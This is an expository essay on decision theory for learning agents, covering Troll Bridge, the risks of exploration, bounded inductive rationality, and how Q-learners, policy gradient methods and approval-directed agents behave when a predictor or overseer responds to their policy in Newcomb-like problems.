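Demski's *Troll Bridge* describes an environment, based on results by Eisenstat, in which forced exploration backfires. An agent wants to cross a bridge guarded by a troll. Crossing safely is worth 10, wading through the stream 0, and being blown up −10. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses for what Demski calls a dumb reason.

In one version, the agent uses probabilities that respect logic, so it gives a probability of 0 to anything it can disprove. Its chicken rule makes it cross if it gives crossing a probability of 0. Otherwise it picks the action with the higher expected value and stays off the bridge if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only when the chicken rule caused the crossing. The agent can then reason as follows:

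1. Suppose I can prove that crossing brings −10.
2. Suppose I cross anyway. The expected value of crossing was −10, less than the 0 for the stream, so only the chicken rule can have made me cross.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing brings −10.
4. So if I can prove that crossing brings −10, then it does. By Löb's theorem, I can prove that crossing brings −10.

The agent never crosses, however small the danger. Suppose an explosion lowered the agent's score by only a millionth of a point and the agent was 99 percent sure that its logic was sound. A normal risk calculation would value crossing at about 9.9, but the agent would still take the stream because it is certain that crossing would lead to an explosion.

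Adding random exploration doesn't help if the troll also counts exploration as a dumb reason for crossing. In the second step, the agent may have crossed because of the chicken rule or because it was exploring, and the troll blows up the bridge either way. Demski reports that a logical-induction agent that explores may cross safely for a long time, earning 10 each time, until it finds the proof and stops. He doesn't give the proof for this case.

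*passing troll bridge* had already responded to an earlier statement of this claim. It finds that a logical inductor probably fails if its probability for a statement jumps to 1 as soon as the statement is proved, and that the original algorithm apparently can fail too. It then limits how many shares a trader can buy at once and adds a rich trader that bets on safe crossings whenever their price falls below 51 cents. In this version, a safe crossing is worth 1 and the stream is worth 0.5, so the agent crosses. The trader earns money except when the agent explores. The argument from Löb's theorem fails because the agent would no longer immediately believe a proof of disaster.

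The argument still has one unproved step, that traders who lose money on average can't outlast a much richer opponent. The post also describes the solution as a hack and predicts that a proper one won't need exploration. The agent crosses only because it wouldn't fully trust a proof, so making the agent more logical could make it less likely to cross.

A Q-learner doesn't search for proofs, but the troll can still punish its exploration. Suppose epsilon is 10 percent, so the agent crosses at random on 5 percent of turns and is blown up each time. If its estimate for crossing starts below 0, these explosions are its only evidence, so the estimate approaches −10 and the agent never crosses by choice. If the estimate starts at 5, the agent crosses by choice on 90 percent of turns and earns 10 each time. Its average reward for crossing is then (0.9 × 10 − 0.05 × 10) / 0.95 ≈ 8.9, so it keeps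 crossing. Demski sees nothing wrong with a learner that avoids an action that has hurt it every time. He is troubled that the logical agents become certain of disaster whatever their experience.

Some commenters think the logical agent's reasoning is sane, since an agent that would cross only because something had gone wrong with its logic should stay away. Demski compares the agent to a chess player who rejects a move because only a bad player would make it, so she expects to play badly afterward. He thinks she should first work out what the move leads to. He accepts that Troll Bridge may be too hard for any agent and that real cases would be rare. But he worries that the chicken rule, which agents need to avoid spurious proofs in the five-and-ten problem, produces a spurious proof here.

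### When a trial differs from a habit

Exploration can mislead an agent even when no troll is involved. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its program and wants someone who would never steal. If the agent steals only as a rare random trial, the interviewer may fail to foresee the theft or excuse it as a one-off. The trial then makes stealing look profitable, even though an agent with a policy of stealing wouldn't get the job.

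Garrabrant gives a version with numbers. The agent chooses between the two bills and also receives a bonus of $100 multiplied by the probability that the market gives to its taking the $5. The market knows the agent's habits but can't predict when it will explore. With epsilon at 1 percent, the agent's income is roughly:

| Agent's habit | Bonus | Income when it takes the $5 | Income when it takes the $10 |
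|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the $5 on 99 percent of turns | $99 | $104 | $109 |
| Takes the $10 on 99 percent of turns | $1 | $6 | $11 |

The agent correctly learns that taking the $10 brings $5 more on that turn, whatever its habit. It therefore converges to taking the $10 and earns about $11 a turn, while an agent with the other habit earns about $104. More exploration wouldn't reveal the other habit's advantage, because no single trial changes the habit that the market has priced in.

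If the predictor could also foresee exploration, trying the $5 would bring the bonus and trying the $10 would lose it, so the agent would learn the right lesson from its trials. What the agent learns therefore depends on whether the predictor foresees each individual choice, including random ones, or only the agent's general habit.

The same thing happens in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose a logical-induction agent plays against an opponent of similar power that tries to copy it. Both start by cooperating. The agent's random defections pay off because the opponent can't foresee them, so the agent learns to defect. The opponent gradually learns to expect defection and defects too, but the agent treats the opponent's change as unrelated to its own choices.

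### Trials that the agent can't take back

Garrabrant points out that exploration can also be dangerous for an agent that makes many decisions. Suppose an agent chooses at random between two actions on 1 percent of its turns, and one of the actions would destroy it. It then has a 0.5 percent chance of destroying itself on each turn and a 99.3 percent chance of doing so within a thousand turns. Lowering epsilon over time delays this, but an agent that is sure to keep trying every action forever, as the Q-learning theorem requires, will eventually take the fatal one.

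*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) discusses Bayes-optimal agents, which choose the actions that are best in the long run according to their current beliefs. If one wrong action could cause a permanent loss, such an agent avoids the actions it believes are dangerous, so it may not explore enough to correct a false belief about them. Thompson sampling explores enough to learn what is best in the long run, but it has to take the risks that the Bayes-optimal agent avoids. An agent can't use a random trial to learn whether an action is safe without exposing itself to the danger.

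### Testing a claim by acting on it

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid random trials and define no reward for options the agent doesn't take. In each of a series of decisions, their agent chooses an option, estimates its reward, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also considers a list of hypotheses, each a simple program that outputs a recommended option and a promised reward in each round.

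The agent counts as a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions. Its estimates must not be higher than its rewards on average, in the long run. And if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have a reason for continuing to reject it. It can get one only by doing what the hypothesis recommends and keeping a record:

record of a hypothesis = sum over its tests of (reward received − reward promised)

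The agent may reject a hypothesis infinitely often only if this record falls without limit.

In the five-and-ten problem, suppose the $10 is worth 1, the $5 is worth 0.5, and the agent always takes the $5 and estimates 0.5. The hypothesis "take the $10 and get 1" predicts more than this estimate in every round, so the agent has to test it. The $10 yields 1 each time and the record stays at 0, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely many times. After that, its estimate must be at least 1. Since the agent can't keep overestimating, it has to earn 1 on average, which it can do only by taking the $10 almost every time.

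Here, the claim that the $10 is worthless doesn't keep the agent from finding out otherwise, because the agent still tests claims that promise more. The Q-learner with high initial estimates also tried both bills for this reason, but its optimism was temporary, whereas the new theory requires the agent to keep testing promising claims.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents exist by holding an auction in each round. Every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the money it has. The highest bidder chooses the action, pays its bid, and receives the reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money, but each gets a small allowance so that it can eventually bid again. For example, hypothesis number *i* could receive 1/(*n* × *i*²) in round *n*. The first hypothesis would then receive about 7.5 in total over the first thousand rounds and 14.4 over the first million. If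 it falsely promises 1 for the $5 bill, it loses 0.5 on each full bid, so it can afford about 15 such tests in the first thousand rounds and only about 14 in the next 999,000.

The auction is deterministic and every choice comes from a winning bid, so there is no separate exploration step for a troll to punish. Whether the agent would cross the bridge depends on how the troll responds to tests of a hypothesis, which the paper doesn't analyse.

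### What the theory guarantees

By the main theorem, if some option always gives at least a certain reward when the agent takes it, and the agent can easily identify the option and the amount, then the agent's average reward will eventually be at least that high. A similar result covers options whose rewards look random to the agent. Suppose the reward for one option is a very remote binary digit of π, which nobody can calculate in time, and the reward for the other is 0.6. The agent learns to take the 0.6, because the digits average 0.5 and no fast program can predict them. Traditional theories of rational choice would require it to calculate the digit.

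In Newcomb's problem, the theorem implies that the agent learns to leave the open box, since this always earns the $1,000,000 if the predictor is accurate. But in Garrabrant's version, if the agent can work out the market's prediction before choosing, the hypothesis "take the $10 and get $10 plus the bonus" is correct every time. By the same theorem, the agent then takes the $10 and loses the large bonus, as the exploring agent did. It aims only at the current round's reward, and its choice can't change a prediction it already knows.

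Regret minimization, the goal behind the poker methods, can lead to lower reward when the environment predicts the agent's choices. Oesterheld and colleagues show this with a version of Newcomb's problem. If *p* is the probability that the agent takes option 1, that option gives a reward of 1/4 + *p*/2, and option 2 gives *p*/4 more. An agent that always takes option 1 gets 0.75 with a regret of 0.25, while one that always takes option 2 has no regret but gets only 0.25.

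They admit that an artificial agent can almost always randomize in a way its environment can't predict, which lets it keep regret low. They object to making this a requirement of rationality, partly because a theory of choice should assume as little as possible about the environment.

The theory's guarantees hold only in the long run, and an agent can behave badly for any finite time before that. The agent must also run slower than the hypotheses it considers. Otherwise, a hypothesis could predict the agent's choice, recommend a different option with a promise of 1, and never be tested. The agent also has to test high promises even if the trial is dangerous. For example, it would test a hypothesis that promised a large reward for driving onto a damaged bridge, and the theory doesn't account for how the crash would affect later decisions.

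When two such agents play each other, the theory doesn't determine the result. In the prisoner's dilemma, they can learn to cooperate almost all the time, which regret-minimizing learners can't do. But they can also learn to defect almost all the time. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees each player only the reward it could secure against the worst possible opponent.

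## What do action values converge to when the environment predicts the agent?

Garrabrant's exploring agent gave up a large bonus because its random trials never changed the habit that the market had predicted. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) proves more general results about learners such as Q-learning and SARSA. The paper is motivated by systems like driverless cars, whose reputation affects how other drivers treat them.

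### Rewards that depend on the whole policy

A Newcomblike decision process has states, actions, rewards, transitions and a discount factor, like an ordinary Markov environment, but its rewards and transitions depend on the agent's policy as well as the state and action. They are defined even for actions the policy never takes, so every action has a true value under any given policy.

Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem has one state and small sums. The open box contains 5, and the closed box contains either 10 or nothing. One-boxing means taking only the closed box, and two-boxing means taking both. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, the predictor fills the closed box with probability p, whatever the agent then does on that turn. So

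value of one-boxing = 10p

value of two-boxing = 5 + 10p

average reward of the policy = p × 10p + (1 − p) × (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p

| Chance of one-boxing | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing | Average reward of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

In every row, two-boxing is worth 5 more than one-boxing, but the agent earns more the less often it two-boxes. The best policy is to always one-box, which earns a reward of 10.

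In a fixed environment, the best policy earns the highest action value in each state, and Q-learning relies on this. Here the best policy earns 10, but the highest action value under that policy is 15. No agent can earn 15 on every turn, because the closed box would be empty for an agent that always took both.

Policy gradient methods have the same problem. The average reward increases with p at a rate of 5, but the usual formula treats the environment as fixed and gives 10p − (5 + 10p) = −5. An agent that followed this gradient with perfectly accurate action values would move towards the worst policy.

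### Why learning can only settle on a ratifiable policy

Bell and colleagues study agents that keep an estimate for each action in each state and choose actions by comparing the estimates. Suppose such an agent meets two conditions:

- In the limit, it takes only actions with the highest estimates.
- If its policy converges, its estimates converge to the true action values under that final policy.

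"Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments" proves that if a value-based agent's policy converges, it must converge to a ratifiable policy, meaning one that chooses only the best actions given how the environment responds to that policy. Suppose the final policy kept taking an action that was worse than another under that policy. The agent's value estimates would eventually reflect the difference, and the agent would move away from the worse action, so the policy would not be final.

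The second condition holds for tabular Q-learning, SARSA and Expected Sarsa if the agent explores forever, uses suitable learning rates, and faces an environment whose response changes smoothly with the policy. The theorem also covers neural networks if their estimates become accurate. In the example above, always two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy. An agent that settles on this policy correctly learns that two-boxing is worth 5 and one-boxing is worth 0.

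Ratifiability comes from philosophy, where ratificationists distinguish a decision from the act that carries it out. Roughly, they hold that a decision is rational only if its acts have the highest expected value given that decision. Bell and colleagues treat the policy as the decision and the sampled action as the act.

They also prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if the environment's response is continuous, meaning that small changes in the policy cause only small changes in rewards and transitions. The proof applies Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to the map from each policy to the set of policies that choose only the best actions in the environment that policy produces. The theorem guarantees that some policy belongs to its own set, which makes it ratifiable.

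If the environment's response doesn't vary continuously with the agent's policy, there may be no ratifiable policy, meaning one that only takes actions that are optimal given that policy. In Death in Damascus, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and he dies if Death, who predicts his policy, is in the same city. Suppose Death goes to Damascus if the man's chance of staying is at least one half, and otherwise to Aleppo. Whatever the man's policy is, the other city is strictly better, but if he commits to going there, Death will go there too. Bell and colleagues argue that continuity is realistic because even a predictor with the agent's source code may have to estimate the probabilities by running the program many times.

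A problem can also have several ratifiable policies with very different expected rewards. Suppose an agent chooses between *a* and *b*, and its opponent draws a choice from the same policy. Each gets 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b*, and nothing if they differ. Three policies are ratifiable. Always choosing *a* earns 2, always choosing *b* earns 1, and choosing *a* a third of the time earns 2/3 on average.

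If the agent stops exploring, the theorem still guarantees that the actions it keeps taking have equal values, but actions it has given up can be better. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) similarly notes that agents that learn a model of their environment learn the value of the actions they take but not of those they don't. This ignorance can help in Newcomb's problem. A purely greedy learner that one-boxes first earns 10, never tries two-boxing, and keeps earning 10.

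Even without exploration, a learner may not settle on the optimal policy. Suppose an agent has two actions and takes the first with probability p. Both actions lose 100 × (p − 0.5)², and the first also earns 1. The best policy takes the first action 50.5 percent of the time. But under that policy the first action is still worth 1 more than the second, so a learner that knows both values won't stay there.

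### Learners that never settle

A learner may not reach a ratifiable policy even when one exists. In the smooth version of Death in Damascus, Death goes to each city with the same probability as the man, and survival is worth 10. If the man stays with probability p, staying is worth 10(1 − p) and fleeing is worth 10p. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability 1/2, which earns 5 on average and is also optimal. An epsilon-greedy agent always favours one city, so it never mixes evenly and can't converge to any policy.

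Switching favourites doesn't help much. With epsilon at 10 percent, the agent goes to its current favourite 95 percent of the time, and so does Death, so the agent earns 20 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.95 a turn on average. It earns the same even if it favours each city on half of all turns, because Death responds to the current policy, not the long-run average.

A softmax agent can mix its actions more evenly. It divides its estimates by a number called the temperature, which shrinks over time, and converts the results into probabilities. Bell and colleagues tested softmax agents on a version of Death in Damascus in which fleeing to Aleppo when Death is there still earns 5. The ratifiable and optimal policy is then to flee two thirds of the time, which earns 6.67 on average. They set the temperature after n turns to 1/nᵏ and ran 20,000 simulations of 5,000 turns for each of many values of k, increasing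 this to 510,000 simulations for closely spaced values between 0.5 and 0.55. They counted a run as a success if the agent's final estimate for fleeing was at least 5.5, compared with the 5 that an agent would learn by always fleeing. The agents reliably found the mixture if the temperature fell slowly enough, and the pattern of success rates changed abruptly at k = 0.5.

Slow cooling isn't always enough. In the Repellor Problem, three actions form a cycle, and each is worth

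probability of the next action + bonus × its own probability

The bonus is positive only when all three probabilities are above a quarter, and it is largest when the agent chooses evenly. Choosing evenly is the only ratifiable policy. But if the agent becomes slightly more likely to take one action, that action becomes the best, so the agent takes it even more often. Once any probability falls below a quarter, the bonus disappears, and each action's value is just the probability of the next action. The third action is then best for an agent that mostly takes the first, and the second is best for one that mostly takes the third. Bell and colleagues prove that a softmax agent almost surely never converges in this problem if its temperature falls to zero and it explores forever with the same learning rate for every action.

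Bell and colleagues' last example is loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, in which the opponent draws its move from the agent's policy. A win earns 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. They simulated a softmax agent and an epsilon-greedy agent with epsilon at 1 percent, five runs each. The epsilon-greedy agents kept switching between moves, and each cycle took longer than the last. Bell and colleagues conjecture, without proof, that neither kind of agent converges.

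Agents do better in this game if they don't converge. The only ratifiable policy is to mix evenly, and it loses 3 a round on average because wins and losses are equally likely but losses are larger. An agent that always plays rock draws every round. At any given moment, the epsilon-greedy agents play one move with 99 percent probability, so they lose only about 0.09 a round.

Even if a policy never converges, the fraction of turns on which the agent takes each action may converge. For problems with one state and exploration that shrinks to zero, Bell and colleagues prove that if these fractions converge, every action whose fraction stays above zero in the limit must earn the same reward when the agent always takes it. In the version of Death in Damascus where fleeing to meet Death earns 5, always fleeing earns 5 and always staying earns 0, so an epsilon-greedy agent can't settle into a fixed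 mix of the two. If it mostly flees, an occasional random stay earns 10 and makes staying look better. The agent then plans to stay, earns 0, and goes back to fleeing. As exploration shrinks, these episodes become rare and the agent earns close to 5 on average, instead of the 6.67 it could earn by mixing.

### Three kinds of predictor

As with Garrabrant's bonus, what the agent learns in Newcomb's problem depends on what the predictor tracks. Bell and colleagues' predictor tracks the probabilities in the policy. A second kind of predictor matches the action that the agent actually takes, including random ones, with a fixed accuracy α. The closed box is then full on a share α of the turns when the agent one-boxes, and on a share 1 − α of those when it two-boxes:

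value of one-boxing = 10α

value of two-boxing = 5 + 10(1 − α) = 15 − 10α

One-boxing is worth more than two-boxing if the predictor's accuracy α is above 0.75. At α = 0.9, one-boxing is worth 9 and two-boxing is worth 6. Neither value depends on the policy, so this is an ordinary fixed environment, as Bell and colleagues note. The convergence theorem for Q-learning therefore applies, and the agent learns to one-box.

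They consider their version more realistic for AI, because a program can at least draw pseudo-random numbers, and anyone with its source code can work out the probabilities it uses. To foresee every random trial, a predictor would also need the random numbers.

A third kind of predictor reads the agent's planned choice before exploration changes it. If the agent plans to one-box, the closed box is full, so one-boxing earns 10 and a random two-boxing earns 15. If it plans to two-box, the closed box is empty, so two-boxing earns 5 and a random one-boxing earns nothing. Two-boxing earns 5 more under either plan, so planning to two-box is the only plan the agent will keep as it learns from its own trials.

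| What the predictor tracks | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing | Where learning can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy's probabilities | 10p | 5 + 10p | Two-boxing |
| The action taken, with accuracy α | 10α | 15 − 10α | One-boxing if α is above 0.75 |
| The planned choice, before exploration | 10 or 0 | 15 or 5 | Two-boxing |

The predictor's overall success rate isn't enough to tell these cases apart. Suppose an epsilon-greedy agent has settled on two-boxing and one-boxes at random on 5 percent of turns. A predictor that tracks its policy predicts one-boxing on an independently random 5 percent of turns, so its forecast matches the action 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5 percent of the time. That is well above the 75 percent threshold, yet the agent learns that one-boxing is worth 0.5 and two-boxing 5.5. Almost all the correct forecasts come on turns when the agent two-boxes. When it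 one-boxes, the forecast is right only 5 percent of the time.

The last column gives the policies at which learning *can* settle, but some learners never settle. Suppose an epsilon-greedy agent faces the predictor that reads plans, estimates each action's value as the plain average of its rewards, and one-boxes first. Its estimate for one-boxing is 10. The first time it two-boxes at random, it earns 15, so it starts planning to two-box, which earns only 5. After two planned two-boxings, the average for two-boxing falls to about 8.3, and the agent returns to one-boxing. From then on, each random two-boxing that earns 15 leads to about one planned two-boxing that earns 5, which keeps the average near 10. With epsilon at 10 percent and no unlucky trials early on, the agent one-boxes on about 90 percent of turns, indefinitely. If it had two-boxed first, its estimates would have been 5 for two-boxing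 and 0 for one-boxing, and it would have stayed with two-boxing.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the agent keeps changing its plan and so never converges. It mostly one-boxes because its single estimate for two-boxing, 10, mixes trials made under two different plans and is wrong under both.

### Is a value learner causal or evidential?

Some people who discuss decision theory for AI have described reinforcement learners as evidential, because one-boxers get more money and a learner repeats whatever got it more money. Others have described them as causal, because they treat their own actions as free choices that nothing else in the world depends on.

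Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, give formulas that help to settle this. They assume a hidden state that may influence both the agent's action and the result, such as the contents of the closed box:

evidential value of a = sum over hidden states s of P(s | a) × expected payoff of a in s

causal value of a = sum over hidden states s of P(s) × expected payoff of a in s

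The two formulas differ only in whether the action counts as evidence about the hidden state. A learner that averages the rewards following each action estimates the evidential formula, because it averages over the hidden states that occurred with that action. The formulas disagree when the predictor matches the agent's actual actions. If the agent's choices within a given policy are random in a way the predictor can't foresee, the action carries no information about the hidden state, so P(s | a) equals P(s) and the formulas agree.

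A learner's estimate can also differ from an action's evidential value when the evidence comes from other people's behaviour. Everitt and colleagues describe a parasite that makes people both fond of cats and ill. Petting a kitten is pleasant and harmless, but it is a sign of infection, so evidential decision theory advises against it and causal decision theory recommends it. An agent that sometimes pets kittens at random would find illness equally common whether or not it petted them, and would learn to pet them. An agent that averaged a log of other people's choices would learn to leave kittens alone, just as the learner with the human driver's log overvalued the drawbridge.

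Even an evidential decision theorist might two-box if she knows her own mind well enough. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023) discusses this argument, known as the tickle defence. Suppose a person feels a tickle in her little finger exactly when the closed box is full. Once she knows whether she feels the tickle, her choice gives her no further evidence about the box, so evidential decision theory also recommends two-boxing. Defenders of the argument claim that knowing one's own beliefs and desires at the end of deliberation has the same effect. Huttegger finds that the defence works in more cases than critics thought, but not for a decision maker who expects not to be fully effective as an agent.

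A policy's probabilities give the learner a similar signal. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, the closed box is full with probability p whichever action the agent draws. So in Bell and colleagues' problem, an agent that treats its policy as settled should two-box under both theories.

The label therefore depends on the predictor and on what the learner assigns values to. Bell and colleagues mention earlier work in which learners assigned values to whole policies, or to other options they chose between, and usually learned to prefer the one with the highest evidential value. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites Bell and colleagues' theorem as a reason to evaluate policies more directly.

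### When an overseer sets the rewards

So far the reward has been the money itself, but many systems learn from scores given by a person or another program, whose beliefs then affect what the system learns. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) studies an agent that maximizes the score it expects from an overseer, who estimates how much good the chosen action did. The agent may predict its score causally or evidentially, and the overseer may calculate it either way.

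Whether the overseer's or the agent's decision theory determines the agent's choice depends on what the overseer sees. If the overseer in Newcomb's problem scores the agent by counting the money at the end, the overseer's decision theory doesn't affect the score, so the agent's own theory determines its choice.

In Oesterheld's second version, someone invests the money without showing it to the overseer, who sees only the agent's action. An evidential overseer gives $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. A causal overseer who thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty gives $500,000 and $501,000. The score now depends only on the action, so causal and evidential agents make the same choice:

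| What the overseer sees | Causal agent, evidential overseer | Evidential agent, causal overseer |
|---|---|---|
| The money | Two-boxes | One-boxes |
| Only the action | One-boxes | Two-boxes |

A causal overseer agrees that an agent that has just one-boxed probably has $1,000,000, so the evidential score is the more accurate estimate of what it earned. But giving that score rewards a choice she considers irrational. To make the agent two-box, she has to report a less accurate score.

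Oesterheld assumes that the agent already has a model of the world and makes a single decision, and he leaves open which theory existing learning algorithms follow. In the version with hidden money, each action has a fixed average score, so the usual convergence theorem applies and a Q-learner learns whatever the overseer's formula favours, regardless of how the predictor treats exploration. If the overseer counts the money, the result again depends on which of the three kinds of predictor the agent faces.

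A designer who wants the overseer's judgement to determine what the agent does should therefore have the overseer score actions before seeing their results. Oesterheld notes that this makes the scores less accurate and may slow learning. If the overseer sees both the action and its results, the designer has to make sure the agent and overseer use the same decision theory.

### Is two-boxing a mistake?

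Philosophers disagree about whether rational decisions have to be ratifiable. One argument for the requirement is that an agent with a ratifiable policy can't do better by taking a different action while the environment's response stays the same. This is the right test in some problems. The ratifiable policy is optimal in Death in Damascus, and in a zero-sum game against an opponent who sees the policy and plays a best response to it, only policies with the best worst case can be ratifiable. But the ratifiable policy earns half the possible reward in Bell and colleagues' Newcomb problem, and it is the worst possible policy in loss-averse rock-paper-scissors.

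Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, defends two-boxing for people who face a realistic predictor. This predictor sorts people into categories by ordinary facts about their background and bases each forecast on how often earlier participants in that category one-boxed. With the usual payoffs, evidential and causal decision theory disagree once the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05 percent, and Neal thinks such a predictor could be that accurate.

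Neal compares the personal version of Newcomb's problem with an impersonal one, in which the predictor fills everyone's closed box if most people in the population one-box and leaves everyone's empty otherwise. A participant who considers herself typical should expect to be rich if she one-boxes and poor if she two-boxes. But in any one population, every two-boxer leaves with $1,000 more than every one-boxer. Neal thinks that causal reasoning is clearly right here, and that the personal version differs only in that the common causes of the choice and the forecast are more complicated. He argues that a participant who knew exactly how her background had influenced both should take both boxes, so she should also take both when she doesn't know.

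The standard reply to two-boxers is "Why ain'cha rich?", since most one-boxers leave with $1,000,000 and most two-boxers with $1,000. This reply fails in the impersonal version, because everyone's closed box has the same contents. In the personal version, a two-boxer expects to leave with only $1,000. Neal holds that this is no reason to one-box, because the expectation comes from her uncertainty about the common causes behind her choice and the forecast. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, whom Neal quotes, rejects the inference from what a participant should do if she knows the causes to what she should do if she doesn't. Her choice is evidence about the box only until she learns the causes, and Ahmed argues that assuming this difference is irrelevant begs the question against evidential decision theory.

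Neal recommends one-boxing if the predictor works by simulating the participant's thoughts, because the participant then can't tell whether she is real or the simulation. If she is the simulation, one-boxing puts $1,000,000 in the real participant's box, and if she is real, it costs her $1,000. If both are equally likely and the simulation cares about the real participant, one-boxing is better by (1,000,000 − 1,000) / 2 = $499,500 on average, even under causal reasoning. Neal points out that a predictor could exactly copy a program running on an ordinary computer, but he doubts that the right decision for such a program must be the same as for a human.

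Neal assumes that no human participant's choice affects later forecasts, which probably means that nobody plays twice. A Q-learner plays thousands of times, and in Bell and colleagues' problem, the predictor responds to the policy as it changes. Moving p from 0 to 1 raises the average reward from 5 to 10. Causal and evidential decision theorists would both set p to 1 if they could do so before the predictor made its prediction. Oesterheld mentions a related argument by other writers, that each theory would recommend replacing itself with a slightly different one.

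For an agent choosing a single action under a fixed policy, two-boxing is worth 5 more and is not a mistake. But a value learner makes this comparison repeatedly, and each shift of its policy towards two-boxing lowers the value of both actions. Its individual choices between actions are correct, but they lead it to a mistaken policy of always two-boxing, which earns 5 a turn when it could have earned 10 with a policy that both theories would have chosen in advance.

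This criticism holds only if the predictor keeps reading the agent's policy as the agent learns. If it had read the policy once, before training, and filled the closed box the same way on every turn, nothing the agent learned could change the contents. Two-boxing would then earn 5 more than one-boxing on every turn, so a learner that settled on it would have found the best policy still available.

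## Does choosing among whole policies do better than valuing actions?

In Bell and colleagues' Newcomb problem, a value learner can settle only on two-boxing, although an agent that one-boxes with probability p earns an average of 5 + 5p per turn. The learner could instead compare whole policies by their average earnings. Policy gradient methods adjust a policy directly, but their usual formula doesn't make this comparison and moves the agent away from one-boxing.

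### The part of the slope that the usual formula misses

The average reward is p times the value of one-boxing plus 1 − p times the value of two-boxing. When p rises, the agent one-boxes more often and the predictor fills the closed box more often. The product rule of calculus separates the two effects:

effect of the agent's own choices = 10p − (5 + 10p) = −5

effect of the predictor's response = p × 10 + (1 − p) × 10 = +10

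Together they give +5, the true slope of 5 + 5p. The ordinary policy gradient contains only the −5. Its derivation drops the environment's probabilities on the assumption that they don't depend on the policy's weights, but here they do. More data or a better critic would only make the estimate of −5 more precise.

If the predictor instead matches the action the agent actually takes, the response term is zero because the action values don't depend on p. At an accuracy of 0.9, the slope is 9 − 6 = +3, and an ordinary policy gradient method learns to one-box. So against both of these predictors, a policy gradient method succeeds or fails exactly where a Q-learner does, and adjusting a policy instead of a table of values doesn't by itself prevent failure.

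### Crediting a copy of the policy

The missing term comes back if the predictor makes its forecast by running a copy of the agent's policy and drawing one action from it. The probability of each turn then contains the policy twice, once for the agent's action and once for the copy's. Taking the logarithm gives one term for each. At p = 0.5, the slope of the log-probability is +2 for one-boxing and −2 for two-boxing, and the four possible turns are equally likely:

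| Agent's action | Copy's action | Reward | Reward × slope for the agent's action | Reward × slope for the copy's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | One-box | 10 | +20 | +20 |
| Two-box | One-box | 15 | −30 | +30 |
| One-box | Two-box | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-box | Two-box | 5 | −10 | −10 |
| Average | | 7.5 | −5 | +10 |

An algorithm that credits only the agent's action gets −5. If it also treats the copy's draw as a decision of the same policy and credits that draw with the agent's reward, it gets the correct +5. This requires a record of what the copy drew, but not a model of the predictor.

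The algorithm also has to train each copy on the right reward. Suppose two copies of one policy play the prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0. If the policy cooperates with probability p, each copy gets 1 + 3p − p² on average, which rises all the way to p = 1. But if each copy learns only from its own reward, the gradient with respect to p is −1 − p, and the copies learn to defect. Also crediting each copy with its partner's reward adds 4 − p, which makes the gradient 3 − 2p, and the copies learn to cooperate. This crediting happens automatically when a team shares one score.

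Some predictors make no draw that could be recorded. A program might calculate p exactly from the agent's source code, or a person might guess it from the agent's reputation.

### Scoring policies by what they earn

A simpler approach is to run each candidate policy for a stretch of turns and compare the average rewards, which would show that always one-boxing earns the most. These averages already include the effect of the predictor's response, so the comparison works even if the learner has no information about the predictor. If the environment always responds the same way to a given policy, each policy has a fixed average reward, and a Q-learning table with one entry per policy would converge to the correct values.

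The learner has to run the policies, because it can't value them correctly from a log of another policy. Suppose the log comes from an agent that one-boxed on 5 percent of turns. The closed box was full on only 5 percent of turns, so one-boxing earned 0.5 on average. Importance sampling would value always one-boxing at 0.5, when it actually earns 10. The estimate is wrong because importance sampling assumes that an action earns the same average reward under both policies.

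Evolution also selects among whole policies. Albert and Heiner's *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem* (2001) studies players who randomly meet predictors that can observe each player's type. One type takes its own predictability into account when calculating expected payoffs and one-boxes. The other ignores it and two-boxes. Evolution favours the one-boxing type, and an explicit causal analysis in the paper shows that this doesn't depend on unusual causal assumptions. With Bell and colleagues' payoffs, one-boxers earn twice as much as two-boxers. If players had offspring in proportion to their earnings, one-boxers would grow from 1 percent of the population to 91 percent in ten generations. A player who looked like a one-boxer but took both boxes would earn 15, so the result holds only if a player's type determines the choice.

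Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past*, considers an agent that faces a series of Newcomb-like problems and repeats whatever was followed by high rewards in similar problems, a rule often called the law of effect. He points out that counterfactuals are untestable, which may make decision theories untestable too, but an agent can follow this rule without settling which are correct. The rule leads to evidential decision theory. Oesterheld calls this result trivial to prove, though people often find it surprising.

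Bell and colleagues' learners also repeat actions that have earned high rewards, yet they can end up two-boxing. The action with the higher average reward depends on whether one-boxing correlates with a full box in the learner's records. Suppose half the records come from an agent that one-boxes 95 percent of the time and half from one that does so 5 percent of the time. Over all the records, one-boxing earned 9.05 on average and two-boxing 5.95, although two-boxing earned 5 more within each half. A learner with records from many policies would therefore learn to one-box. But once it settles on a policy, its new records all come from that policy, and two-boxing has the higher average again.

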